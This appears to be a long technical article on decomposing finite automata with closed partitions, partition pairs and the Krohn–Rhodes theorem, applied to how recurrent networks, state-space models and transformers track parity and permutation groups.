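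One part counts the 1s at the end of the string, up to two, and the other counts the 0s in the same way. Together they have nine combinations of states, but the machine has only four states. Both parts also record the last symbol, because a string that ends in 1 has no trailing 0s. Two parts can therefore hold overlapping information even when neither part uses the other's state.

Splitting a counter modulo 12 into counters modulo 4 and modulo 6 is more obviously wasteful. Both parts track parity, and replacing the second with a counter modulo 3 loses no information. Gaži and Rovan call a split redundant if one can coarsen at least one of its closed partitions in this way and still have a product of zero. The two-symbol machine's split is not redundant, although its parts overlap.

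Gaži and Rovan also show how much the sizes of the parts can vary. For any n = k + rs, with r and s at least 2, there is a minimal DFA with n states whose only non-redundant split has parts of k + r and k + s states. They start with an r-by-s machine that splits perfectly, then add k waiting states before it. The machine passes through these one at a time on an extra symbol, and each part needs its own copy of every waiting state. With ten states, the parts can have 2 and 5 states, 4 and 4, or 8 and 8. A report that a machine decomposes should therefore include the sizes of the parts.

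### Cost

A machine with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states. Computing the closure of each pair takes at most n − 1 merges, and each merge requires looking up one pair of next states per symbol. With k symbols, computing all the closures takes at most about kn³/2 lookups. For the machine in the first section that tracks ten parities, with 1,024 states and ten symbols, this is about 5.4 billion lookups, which an ordinary computer can manage.

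Adding the pair closures together to find every closed partition can take far more steps than computing the closures. If each symbol sends all states to the same next state, for example, every partition is closed. A ten-state machine of this kind has 45 pair closures but 115,975 closed partitions. *Closed partition lattice and machine decomposition* (Lee and Yannakakis, 2002) presents efficient algorithms for constructing the lattice and decomposing machines, but listing every closed partition still takes at least one step per partition.

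To decide whether a parallel split exists, it is enough to compare the closures of pairs of states with one another, without building the whole lattice. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are non-trivial and their product is zero. The closure of two states that share a block in π₁ refines π₁, and the closure of two that share a block in π₂ refines π₂, so the product of these closures is also zero. The ten-state example needs at most 990 comparisons.

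The split found this way may be poor, because fine partitions give large quotient machines. For the ten-state reset machine, two pair closures could give two parts of nine states each. A much better split gives each state a four-bit code and uses four two-state machines, one per bit. Each symbol sets every bit directly, so no bit depends on another. Finding such a split requires searching for coarser partitions, which can take a lot of computation.

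### Partition pairs

A closed partition describes a part of the machine whose next state depends only on its own present state and the input symbol. Hartmanis and Stearns used partition pairs to describe parts that also depend on the state of other parts. Partitions π and π′ form a partition pair (π, π′) if, on every symbol, any two states in the same block of π move to states in the same block of π′. The present block of π and the symbol then determine the next block of π′. A partition π is closed exactly when (π, π) is a partition pair.

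For example, in the machine that stores its last two symbols, let π group the states by the newer symbol and π′ group them by the older one. Then (π, π′) is a partition pair, because the newer symbol becomes the older one at the next step. The single-block partition also forms a pair with π, because the next symbol read becomes the newer symbol regardless of the present state.

A five-state machine from Curtis shows how to use partition pairs to measure what a part needs from the others. The symbols are renamed a and b here, and the dash marks a transition the designer left unspecified.

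| State | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | – | 4 |

Suppose one part stores only whether the state is in {1, 3, 5} or in {2, 4}. This partition is almost closed. On b, every state moves to the other block. On a, states 2 and 4 move to {1, 3, 5} and state 1 moves to {2, 4}, but state 3 moves to 5, which is in the same block. The part can update correctly if it also receives one bit indicating whether the machine is in state 3.

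The part stores the partition τ = {1, 3, 5 | 2, 4} and receives the partition κ = {1, 2, 4, 5 | 3} from the rest of the machine. Their product, κ·τ = {1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3}, forms a partition pair with τ. Curtis proves that, in general, a part can store τ and receive κ exactly when (κ·τ, τ) is a partition pair.

This rule covers every way of connecting the parts. In a parallel split, κ has a single block for each part, so no information passes between them. In a chain, each part receives information only from earlier parts. If the parts exchange information in loops, the same condition still determines what information each part needs. Partition pairs can therefore describe a machine that almost splits, which a yes-or-no test for closed partitions cannot do.

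Steinby (1973), in *On Pair Algebras and State-Information in Automata*, considers partitions a satisfactory model as long as each state of the machine has exactly one code in the system that implements it. Trained networks often break this condition. The parity networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained, for example, kept several redundant states for the same parity.

### Splitting the answer without splitting the states

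The parallel theorem concerns a machine's state behaviour, meaning how it moves from state to state. A weaker condition is enough if only a DFA's acceptance or rejection of each string matters. Gaži and Rovan study this case through "assisted problem solving", in which one automaton, the advisor, supplies information that lets a second automaton, the solver, be smaller. They distinguish several kinds of split by what the states of the two parts must determine after any string.

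| Kind of split | What the two parts must reveal |
|---|---|
| State behaviour | the original state, with exactly one pair of part states for each |
| State-identifying | the original state, which may have several pairs of part states |
| Acceptance-identifying | the answer, where the original accepts exactly when both parts accept |
| Weak acceptance-identifying | the answer, by any fixed rule |

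Even when a DFA has a state-behaviour split, checking each part separately is not always enough to decide acceptance. Consider strings over a, b and c, and let i be the number of a's modulo 3 and j the number of b's modulo 5. Suppose a DFA accepts only when (i, j) is (0, 0) or (2, 4). Its 15 states split into a counter modulo 3 and a counter modulo 5. If the first counter accepts at 0 and 2, and the second at 0 and 4, then both also accept at (0, 4) and (2, 0), where the DFA rejects, so the acceptance rule must use both counts together.

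Conversely, a minimal DFA can have no parallel split of its state behaviour even though two smaller DFAs together determine which strings it accepts. One example is the nine-state minimal DFA for strings made of a multiple of four a's followed by a positive multiple of four b's. A string belongs to this language exactly when a six-state DFA and a five-state DFA both accept it. The six-state DFA checks that a multiple of four a's comes first and that only b's follow. The five-state DFA checks that the number of b's is a positive multiple of four.

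The garbage state causes the difference. Once an a appears after a b, the nine-state DFA enters its garbage state and stays there, while the second small DFA keeps counting b's. Several pairs of part states then correspond to the same garbage state, which a state-behaviour split does not allow.

For a minimal DFA, every acceptance-identifying split is also state-identifying. The two parts together recognise the same language as the minimal DFA, so any two strings that lead the parts to the same pair of states must be equivalent. Equivalent strings reach the same state in a minimal DFA, so the pair determines that state.

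Closed partitions can also help find splits of the accept/reject answer. A weak acceptance-identifying split exists if two non-trivial closed partitions have a product in which no block mixes accepting and rejecting states. In a minimal DFA, the only closed partition with this property is zero, so the condition is the same as for a state-behaviour split. The nine-state DFA shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a perfect split, where the minimal DFA accepts an input exactly when both smaller DFAs do and their sizes multiply to its size, the two DFAs also split its state behaviour.

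### How minimisation can remove a split

The garbage state can hide a split even in a machine with five states. One example is the minimal DFA for strings with an even number of a's followed by an even number of b's, where either number may be zero. A0 and A1 track the parity of the a's, B0 and B1 track the parity of the b's once the first b has been read, and G is the garbage state.

| State | Next state on a | Next state on b |
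|---|---|---|
| A0 (start, accepting) | A1 | B1 |
| A1 | A0 | G |
| B0 (accepting) | G | B1 |
| B1 | G | B0 |
| G | G | G |

Six of the ten pairs collapse everything. The others give three non-trivial closed partitions:

- {A0 | A1 | B0, B1 | G}
- {A0 | A1 | B0, B1, G}
- {A0, A1 | B0, B1, G}

All three put B0 and B1 together, so no product of them is zero and the machine has no parallel split.

Gaži and Rovan then replace G with two garbage states, G0 and G1, which keep tracking the parity of the b's. The new DFA accepts the same strings, and the partitions {A0 | A1 | B0, B1 | G0, G1} and {A0, A1, B0, G0 | B1, G1} are both closed and have a product of zero. The six-state machine therefore splits into parts with four and two states, each smaller than the five-state minimal DFA.

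Minimisation merges G0 with G1 and removes this split. Hartmanis and Stearns warned about the problem in a 1962 paper on the dangers of state reduction. Yoeli explains that reducing a machine preserves only the closed partitions that put any two states the reduction merges in the same block. The partition that tracks the parity of the b's separates G0 from G1, so the reduction removes it.

Gaži and Rovan show that if the lattice of closed partitions is distributive, meaning that ρ + (π₁·π₂) always equals (ρ + π₁)·(ρ + π₂), any parallel split of the state behaviour carries over to the minimal DFA, with parts that are no larger. The six-state machine's lattice is not distributive. Let ρ join only G0 and G1, and let π₁ and π₂ be the four-block and two-block partitions above. Then ρ + (π₁·π₂) is ρ, while (ρ + π₁)·(ρ + π₂) is π₁, which also joins B0 with B1.

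Anyone who finds no parallel split in a minimal DFA extracted from a network should therefore also test the larger machine that clustering or state merging produces before minimisation.

Yoeli offers another way to recover lost splits, by letting blocks overlap. In the five-state machine, the blocks {A0, A1, B0, G} and {B1, G} share the garbage state. On b, every state in either block moves into the other, and on a, every state can stay in its block. These two blocks define a two-state machine that tracks the parity of the b's, and the partition {A0 | A1 | B0, B1 | G} gives the four-state machine. Together the two machines reproduce the split, even if we don't know that G was once two states. The search is larger, however, because a set of states has many more overlapping covers than partitions, and Yoeli left the design of efficient techniques to later research.

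## One-way chains of simple machines and the Krohn–Rhodes theorem

The minimal DFA for Tomita's language 2, the string 10 repeated any number of times, has three states and no non-trivial closed partition, so it cannot split into a chain of smaller machines. In the table, S is the start state and the only accepting state, T is the state after an unmatched 1, and G is the garbage state.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
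|---|---|---|
| S | G | T |
| T | S | G |
| G | G | G |

A machine with one more state can do the same job and splits into two machines with two states each. The first stores the last symbol read, and starts as if that symbol had been 0. The second stores a flag that starts as "intact" and changes permanently to "broken" when the new symbol equals the stored one. The first machine never reads the flag, so the two form a chain.

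The pair "0, intact" stands for S, "1, intact" stands for T, and both pairs with a broken flag stand for G. This correspondence holds after every symbol, so the four-state machine simulates the three-state one. Its only extra state is a second copy of the garbage state. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes announced in 1962 that adding copies of states is always enough to turn a finite automaton into a chain of very simple machines, and published the full proof in 1965.

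### Permutations and resets

The theorem depends on how strings act on states. Each symbol defines a map from the set of states to itself, and a string defines the map that results from applying its symbols in order. The maps defined by all strings form the machine's transition monoid. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, which here is the map for the empty string. Although there are infinitely many strings, a machine with n states has at most n^n such maps.

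The DFA for language 2 has six maps, those of the empty string, 0, 1, 01, 10 and 00. The string 101 has the same map as 1, and both 00 and 11 send every state to G. The counter modulo 6 also has six maps, which add 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 modulo 6. Each of the counter's maps has an inverse, so they form a group.

In a permutation machine, every symbol permutes the states, so two different states never merge and the transition monoid is a group. In a reset machine, every symbol either leaves all states unchanged or sends them all to the same state. A reset machine with two states is a flip-flop, a single bit that a symbol can set to 0, set to 1 or leave unchanged. Both machines in the chain for language 2 are flip-flops.

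### What Krohn and Rhodes proved

By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, every finite automaton has a cascade of flip-flops and permutation machines that imitates it. The groups of the permutation machines can all be simple, which means that they have no non-trivial quotient group. If the elements of a simple group are merged into blocks so that the blocks of two elements always determine the block of their product, then either each element has its own block or all the elements share one. Counters modulo a prime have simple groups, and there are also larger simple groups in which the order of operations matters.

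The only simple groups the cascade needs are those that divide the automaton's transition monoid. One monoid divides another if it can be obtained by taking a subset of the other's elements that is closed under combination and merging elements of that subset consistently. In every cascade that imitates the automaton, each of these groups must also divide the transition monoid of some component. A cascade of parity machines and flip-flops therefore cannot count modulo 3, however many it contains.

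Flip-flops are enough if no string moves two or more states around a cycle. Such an automaton is called counter-free, and the languages whose minimal DFAs are counter-free are the star-free languages. One can build these from individual strings with union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. Language 2 is star-free even though its description uses repetition, because it contains exactly the strings that do not begin with 0, do not end with 1, and contain neither 00 nor 11.

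Languages 1, 4 and 7 are star-free too. Languages 3 and 5 require parity machines, and language 6 requires a counter modulo 3.

### Building the chain

Oded Maler, among others, has written a constructive proof that tracks sets of states instead of single states. In a short version of this idea, each machine in the chain rules out one more state of the original n-state machine.

1. The first machine stores one state that the original is certainly not in. If the next symbol permutes the states, it moves the excluded state in the same way. Otherwise the symbol leads to fewer than n states, and the machine stores one that the symbol never leads to.
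2. The second machine excludes another state in the same way from the n − 1 that remain. It reads both the symbol and the state of the first machine, which together determine how the remaining states move.
3. Further machines continue until n − 1 states are excluded. The one left over is the current state.
4. Every machine built so far either permutes its states or resets them, depending on what it reads. Split each one into a permutation machine followed by a reset machine. The permutation machine stores the product g of all permutations so far and ignores resets. The reset machine stores a state r chosen so that g moves r to the correct state. A permutation changes only g, and a reset changes only r.
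5. Break each group into simple groups, and give the states of each reset machine binary codes so that one flip-flop can store each bit.

For language 2, reading a 1 never leads to S and reading a 0 never leads to T. The first machine can therefore store "not S" after a 1 and "not T" after a 0, which is the same as storing the last symbol. The second machine then distinguishes T from G after a 1, and S from G after a 0. This is the chain described at the start.

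For a DFA with n states, the machines from steps 1 to 3 can have n, n − 1, and so on down to 2 states, which gives n! combinations of states. A three-state DFA has 6 combinations, of which the example uses 4, and a ten-state DFA has more than 3.6 million. Step 4 can add more, because a group can have many more elements than the machine has states. Maler and Amir Pnueli proved in 1990 that exponential growth is unavoidable for some automata.

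If every symbol permutes the states, the first three steps do not simplify the machine. The excluded state follows the same transitions as the current state, so the first machine is a copy of the original. Any simplification must then come from the group that these permutations generate.

### Smaller machines with the same group

A permutation machine with group G has a larger version whose states are the elements of G. On a symbol x, this version moves from g to gx, where gx means applying g first and then x. Its closed partitions correspond exactly to the subgroups of G. For a subgroup H, the block that contains g is the coset Hg, the set of all products hg with h in H. The symbol x moves this block to Hgx.

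The alternating group A5 is a simple group made up of the 60 even permutations of five items, those that an even number of swaps can produce. A five-state machine can track the position of one item while A5 rearranges all five. The permutations in A5 can carry any block of a closed partition onto any other, so all blocks have the same size. That size must divide 5, which is prime, so the machine has no non-trivial closed partition.

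The 60-state version tracks the whole arrangement, and has closed partitions from two useful subgroups:

- The 12 even permutations that leave a chosen item in place form a copy of the smaller group A4. Their five cosets record where that item is.
- A permutation that moves all five items around a cycle generates a subgroup of five elements. Its 12 cosets record the arrangement up to a cyclic renaming of the items.

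The two subgroups share only the identity, because 12 and 5 have no common factor. The product of the two partitions is therefore zero, and the 60-state machine splits in parallel into machines with 5 and 12 states. The split is perfect, since 5 × 12 = 60.

But neither part has a simpler group. The permutations that leave every block of a partition in place always correspond to a quotient of the group, and A5 has no quotients except itself and the trivial group. Each part therefore still has 60 different maps in its transition monoid, and the five-state part is the same machine that had no split. Each part has fewer states than the original machine, but in the Krohn–Rhodes sense it is just as difficult.

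The group S3 of all permutations of three items is not simple, and its six-state machine splits in two different ways. Let s be a swap of two items and r a rotation of all three.

| Split | First part | Second part | Does the second part read the first? | Maps in the second part's monoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | parity, 2 states | position of one item, 3 states | no | 6 |
| Chain | parity, 2 states | amount of rotation, 3 states | yes | 3 |

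In the chain, s changes only the parity, and r rotates the second part forwards if the parity is even and backwards if it is odd. The second part is therefore a counter modulo 3 that can run in either direction. The parallel parts are independent, but one of them still needs all six permutations. No split produces parts that are both independent and simple counters. If the state of each counter doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, neither does their combined state when they run side by side, but order matters in S3.

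### Networks whose neurons form a chain

Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, applied this theory to RNNs in which each neuron receives only the input, its own value and the values of earlier neurons. When the recurrent weights are positive and the activation is tanh or the sign function, the regular languages these networks can recognise are exactly the star-free ones.

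A single sign neuron shows why. Its update is h' = sign(wh + v), where w is its weight on its own value and v depends on the symbol and the earlier neurons. With w = 1, the neuron is a flip-flop, since v = 2 sets it to +1, v = −2 sets it to −1, and v = 0 leaves it unchanged. But whenever w is positive, a larger h never produces a smaller h' for a given v. The neuron therefore cannot swap its two values, which it would need to do to count in cycles.

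Knorozova and Ronca show that neurons with negative weights can recognise more languages. With w = −1 and v = 0, the neuron changes sign at every step, so it can recognise the strings of even length, a language that is not star-free. To track whether the number of a's in a string of a's and b's is even, a single neuron would need a weight of −1 on a and +1 on b. Second-order neurons allow this because their weights depend on the symbol. In principle, adding neurons that implement the other finite simple groups would let such chains recognise all regular languages, but the two-element group is the only group for which Knorozova and Ronca construct a neuron.

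Whether a network forms a chain can also depend on the coordinates used to describe it. In the two-unit parity network from the discussion of grids, each unit reads the other. Its units always add up to 1, however, and their difference d = h_1 − h_2 follows a rule of its own:

d' = tanh(0.75d) on 0, and d' = −tanh(0.75d) on 1.

A single second-order neuron thus computes everything the two units compute. Someone who looked only at which weights are non-zero would see a loop between two neurons and miss this.

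### Layers as parts of a chain

Many recurrent language models stack several recurrent layers, with each layer reading only the input and the layers below it. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats these layers as a cascade. On a computer, each layer can take only finitely many values, so it has a finite transition monoid. The whole network's monoid lies inside the wreath product of the layers' monoids, which is the algebraic form of a cascade. The transition monoid of the minimal DFA for any language the network recognises must divide this product. The network therefore cannot recognise a language that needs a simple group no layer can supply, whatever its weights.

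Changing the order of evaluation can change which machine a network implements, because computer arithmetic rounds. In 32-bit floating point, (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 equals 0, although 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) equals 1. The number format also matters. Nowak and colleagues compare two versions of a diagonal state-space model, a type of RNN in which each coordinate of the hidden state follows its own linear rule h' = λh + b, where λ and b may depend on the input symbol. The network cannot track parity with floating-point numbers and no negative λ, but it can with unsigned integers, which wrap around to 0 when they exceed their maximum. In three-bit arithmetic, for example, 7 × 7 = 49 becomes 1, so repeated multiplication by 7 alternates between 1 and 7.

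The number of layers such a network needs depends on the group. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) allow λ to be a complex number, so that a coordinate can rotate. They prove that k layers can track a group at finite precision if and only if the group can be broken into a series of k Abelian factors, meaning that the order of operations does not matter within a factor. One layer is enough for any counter, S3 needs two, and no number of layers is enough for A5. The two layers for S3 can implement the chain in the table above. The first multiplies its value by −1 at each swap, and the second rotates by 120 degrees in a direction that depends on the first layer's value.

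Training often fails to find these chains. Shakerinava and colleagues trained four kinds of diagonal model on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. A model passed if the best of three random seeds scored above 90% accuracy at length 100 or more. No two-layer model passed on S3 or A4, although two layers are enough for both groups in theory. A single-layer RNN with a non-linear update reached length 1,000 on both. No model, including the RNN, passed on A5.

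Stacking layers did help in one case. A type of model that can change sign but cannot rotate failed with one layer on a task that combines parity with a counter modulo 4. With two layers, it worked up to length 360. A counter modulo 4 is a chain of two parity machines with a carry, so the second layer supplied the missing machine. For S3, training also succeeded when the weights started close to a hand-built solution, and the model gave correct answers on sequences at least four times longer than those in training. The difficulty is therefore in reaching the solution, which is stable once training gets near it.

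### Language models that compose permutations

These results establish which chains a network could contain. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which ones trained networks use. Their networks were transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state, but a finite-state machine can perform the task. The model reads a sequence of permutations and must give the product so far at every step. The machine has 6 states and the group S3 for permutations of three objects, and 120 states and the group S5 for five.

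For each group, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations. They used 90% for training and the rest for analysis. In most experiments, they started with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it on the permutation task for 20 epochs.

The trained models fell into two clusters. Models in one cluster appear to combine neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, doubling the length at each layer. Seven doublings are enough for 100 steps. Models in the other cluster first compute the parity of the whole product, then find the rest of the answer by similar doubling. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked through the sequence one step at a time.

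Parity is a quotient of the task's machine by a closed partition that puts the even permutations in one block and the odd ones in the other. It is also a quotient of the group, so the parities of two segments determine the parity of their product. A model can compute the parity of a sequence by counting its odd permutations in any order. For S5, parity is the only non-trivial quotient group, and it leaves A5, the group of even permutations.

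To see where each model computed parity, Li and colleagues used two methods:

- They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the parity or the full answer from the model's internal vectors at each layer. In models that compute parity first, the parity became readable in early layers. At about the second layer, a probe on the S3 models gave the correct answer a probability of 1/3, as one would expect if it could tell only the parity, since three permutations share each parity.
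- They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored some of the internal vectors from the original run to see whether the original answer returned. In the same models, this located the parity computation at roughly layers 3 to 5. The other cluster showed no separate stage for parity.

They also found attention heads (the components that let a transformer combine information from different positions) that focus on odd permutations. Each head's score is the percentage of sequence lengths at which it attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The table gives the three highest scores in one model of each type, averaged over 100 sequences.

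| Task | Model type | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | parity first | 90%, 86%, 67% |
| S3 | no parity stage | 3%, 3%, 2% |
| S5 | parity first | 84%, 81%, 50% |
| S5 | no parity stage | 6%, 4%, 3% |

The two types also failed differently. Both were almost perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped sharply. Models that computed parity first still gave the right parity at lengths where their full answer was wrong, whereas in the other models parity and the full answer failed at the same length. The other models generally handled longer sequences better and learned faster, so using the quotient brought no advantage in accuracy.

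In the S3 models that compute parity first, the internal vectors near the last layer form a triangular prism. One direction separates even from odd permutations. In the directions perpendicular to it, the vectors form three clusters, each with one even and one odd permutation. In one example from Li and colleagues, each cluster contains the two permutations that put the third object in the same place. This grouping is a closed partition, so together with parity it matches the parallel split of the S3 machine.

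The match does not mean that the model computes the two parts independently. Other models paired the permutations differently, and only three of the six possible pairings of even with odd permutations give closed partitions. The doubling procedure also combines whole segments, which requires more than updating a state by one symbol. Where the third object ends up after two segments depends on where the second segment moves the position that the object reached after the first. The second segment's cluster does not determine this without its parity. If the model stores a segment only as a parity and a cluster, the cluster computation must use the parity, so the parts form a chain.

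Which mechanism a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and very little on its size. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each mechanism. Pythia models usually computed parity first if they started from random weights, but not if they had already been trained on text. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the mechanism. Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned by training it on another task first. Training it to predict parity made it compute parity first, and training it to predict the next symbol in documents with uneven symbol frequencies had the opposite effect. Training it on random documents had no effect.

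Li and colleagues caution that a model using a given mechanism must pass the tests for it, but passing does not prove that the model uses that mechanism. Still, the contrast between the clusters is hard to explain unless the models in them compute differently. Within the training length, both types of model behave like the same machine, which always has a parity quotient, but only some of the models appear to compute that quotient separately.

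### The same machine with and without feedback

Small digital circuits make it easy to check that different wiring can produce the same behaviour. Hanson and Walker's two circuits for the tollbooth counter already showed that the same counter can run with loops or as a chain. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) gives an even smaller example with four states and two bits.

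Both circuits have two bits, and their only input is the passage of time. In the first circuit, one bit becomes the AND of both bits and the other becomes their OR, so each bit depends on the other. In the second circuit, the first bit keeps its value and the second becomes the OR of both, so information flows only from the first bit to the second.

| State | Next state | Code in the AND/OR circuit | Code in the COPY/OR circuit |
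|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 00 | 00 |
| B | B | 01 | 11 |
| C | B | 10 | 10 |
| D | D | 11 | 01 |

Both circuits implement the same automaton, which the first two columns describe completely. They differ only in the codes they give its states. In the second circuit, the first bit records which block of the closed partition {A, D | B, C} the state is in, so it can update without the other bit. Neither bit of the first circuit records the block.

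Telling the circuits apart would require looking at how the codes change or, in an RNN, at how the parts of the hidden state affect one another.

Hanson and Walker also rewire a feedback circuit made of two XNOR gates and one XOR gate. The circuit has eight states, and in its one-way version the first bit flips at every step, the second stays the same, and the third copies the second. To keep the number of states unchanged, this method needs a nested sequence of closed partitions, each of which cuts every block of the previous one in half. If no such sequence exists, a one-way version may need extra states, as the chain for language 2 does.

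## Applying the test to a network that tracks two parities

The two-parity machine from the first section is small enough to extract and test for closed partitions on paper. The calculation below is for an idealised network. No published study appears to have extracted an automaton from a trained RNN and tested it for closed partitions.

The closest work applies the algebra to hand-written models of brain circuits. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (Dehghani, 2026) models two common circuits as finite machines. In divisive normalisation, the pooled activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response. In winner-take-all competition, two groups of neurons compete until one suppresses the other. The competition model has eight states and settles into a fixed state under any constant input, but repeating a certain pair of inputs makes it alternate between two states. When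 the winner sets the input to a four-state normalisation model, the combined machine has a cycle that changes both parts together, which does not exist without the coupling.

### From hidden vectors to three partitions

Suppose a network reads a's and b's and outputs both parities after every symbol. A researcher could look for independent parts as follows.

1. Run the network on many strings and extract a machine. Keep the version from before minimisation as well, since trained networks often have redundant states, as van Rossem and Saxe found.
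2. Check each transition with many hidden vectors. The grid method, as Weiss and colleagues describe it, uses only one vector per cell, so an unrepresentative vector can give a wrong transition.
3. Compute the closure of every pair of states, and look for two closures whose product is zero.
4. Test whether the blocks also describe how the hidden vectors move.

If extraction gives the correct four-state transition table, merging EE with OO forces OE to merge with EO, because the symbol a takes EE to OE and OO to EO. Merging any other pair likewise forces the remaining two states to merge, so the six closures give three distinct partitions.

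| Pairs merged at the start | Closure | What the blocks record |
|---|---|---|
| EE–EO, OE–OO | {EE, EO \| OE, OO} | parity of the a's |
| EE–OE, EO–OO | {EE, OE \| EO, OO} | parity of the b's |
| EE–OO, OE–EO | {EE, OO \| OE, EO} | parity of the total |

The product of any two of these partitions is zero, so the machine splits in three different ways into two parallel machines with two states each.

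| Parts | Changed by a | Changed by b |
|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | a's | b's |
| a's and total | both | total |
| b's and total | total | both |

### Which split does the network use?

A network can use any of the three splits, though the split into a's and b's looks the most natural because each symbol changes only one part. For example, two networks could each have two units that take the value +1 for even and −1 for odd. One network stores the parities of the a's and the b's, and the other stores the parities of the a's and the total.

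| State | Units for a's and b's | Units for a's and total |
|---|---|---|
| EE | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| OE | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
| EO | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) |
| OO | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

Both networks use the same four corners of a square and can give the same answers. Extraction returns the same transition table for both, so the algebra alone cannot determine which pair of parities a network stores.

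The positions of the hidden vectors can help identify which two parities a network stores. In the network that stores the parities of the a's and the b's, one straight line separates even from odd a's, and another separates even from odd b's. No straight line separates even from odd totals, because the states with an even total lie at opposite corners. In the other network, no straight line separates even from odd b's.

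This clue disappears if a network has a third unit for the remaining parity. The four hidden vectors then lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate the two blocks of any of the three partitions. A linear classifier could recover all three parities perfectly, so its accuracy would be no reason to prefer one pair.

The number of possible splits grows quickly with the number of parities, because we can replace any parity with the sum of itself and another parity without losing information. A machine that tracks three parities has 28 different splits into three two-state parts, and one that tracks ten has about 10^23 splits into ten such parts.

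Other counters can have fewer or more splits. Gaži and Rovan note that a DFA has a perfect split if it checks whether the number of a's is divisible by k and the number of b's by l, for any k and l of at least 2. With k = 2 and l = 3, the six-state machine has only two non-trivial closed partitions, so it has only one parallel split. With k = l = 3, there are four such partitions, each with three blocks, and any two of them give a split, so there are six splits.

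### When the task needs only the total

If the task requires only the parity of the total, the minimal DFA is the two-state machine that accepts strings of even length. This machine cannot be split into independent parts, even if the network still holds all four states.

Gaži and Rovan's guarantee that a split survives minimisation does not apply here, because the two-parity machine's lattice of closed partitions is not distributive. Merging EE with OO and OE with EO collapses the partitions for the a's and the b's into a single block each, so neither part survives, although together they determined the answer.

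How much minimisation removes depends on the accepting states. There are 16 ways to choose them.

| Number of accepting states | Choices | States in the minimal DFA | Parallel split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | no |

A yes-or-no task can therefore test for this split only if it has one or three accepting states. Tomita's language 5 is suitable because its only accepting state is EE.

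### One wrong transition

A single wrong transition can change the result of the exact test. Suppose the extracted table wrongly shows EE staying at EE on the symbol a, while the other seven transitions are correct. Merging EE with EO then forces EE to merge with OO, because a leaves EE in place and takes EO to OO. Since b takes EE to EO and OO to OE, OE must merge too, which puts all four states in one block. Of the three partitions, only the one for the parity of the b's remains closed.

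The two machines no longer run in parallel but form a chain, in which the second reads the state of the first. The first machine still tracks the parity of the b's, and the second tracks what the table treats as the parity of the a's. When an a arrives, the second machine flips if the number of b's so far is odd, and moves to "even" if it is even.

The two other possible mistakes in this transition have similar effects.

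| Wrong next state for EE on a | Parity partition that remains closed |
|---|---|
| EE | parity of the b's |
| EO | parity of the total |
| OO | parity of the a's |

A parity partition stays closed only if the wrong state shares a block with OE, the correct state. Any two different states share a block in exactly one of the three partitions, so each of the 24 possible single errors leaves only one parity partition closed and destroys the parallel split.

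Here the string a would reveal the mistake, because the machine would report an even number of a's. In a larger machine, the error might affect a state that test strings rarely reach. If each of the 10,240 transitions in the ten-parity machine had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole table would have a 36% chance of being correct.

A more forgiving test counts how many transitions would have to change to make a partition closed. If EE stays at EE on a, the partitions for the parity of the a's and the parity of the total each need one change. But the partition {EE | OE, EO, OO}, which doesn't correspond to any parity, needs only two. On a machine this small, the count barely distinguishes a damaged split from no split, so the researcher needs to return to the hidden vectors.

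### Checking the blocks in hidden space

A closed partition of the extracted machine describes a transition table. For the network to have a matching part, there must also be a map p that assigns each hidden vector to a block and satisfies

p(f(h, x)) = g(p(h), x).

f is the network's update rule, and g is the transition function of the quotient machine. The left side updates the network and then finds the block, while the right side finds the block and then updates the quotient machine. If the two agree for every reachable hidden vector and every symbol, they also agree over strings of any length. A parallel split needs two such maps, one for each part, which together identify the automaton's state.

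To measure violations, a researcher can take many hidden vectors from one block, feed the network the same symbol from each, and count how often the new vectors fall into different blocks. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this a non-determinism conflict when it happens with clusters. The same count works for blocks that contain several clusters.

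Some trained networks pass this check for individual states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks whose recurrent neurons received noise during training. In these networks, a given symbol always took all the points in a cluster to the same next cluster. The clusters gave the minimal DFA for every problem in the study, including Tomita's language 3.

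The same study found a network for an addition task in which only one recurrent neuron sent signals back to the recurrent layer. That neuron is an independent part, visible directly in the weights, because its next value depends only on its current value and the next symbol.

Even rare violations matter for parity, because a wrong flip stays wrong until another error cancels it. If a fraction v of updates violates the equation, independently of one another, the quotient machine agrees with the network after n symbols with probability

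(1 + (1 − 2v)^n)/2.

With v at 1%, agreement is only 57% after 100 symbols, barely better than chance.

A researcher can also train two models to predict the next block, one from the current block and symbol, and the other from those plus the rest of the hidden vector. If the map is exact, the extra information cannot improve the prediction.

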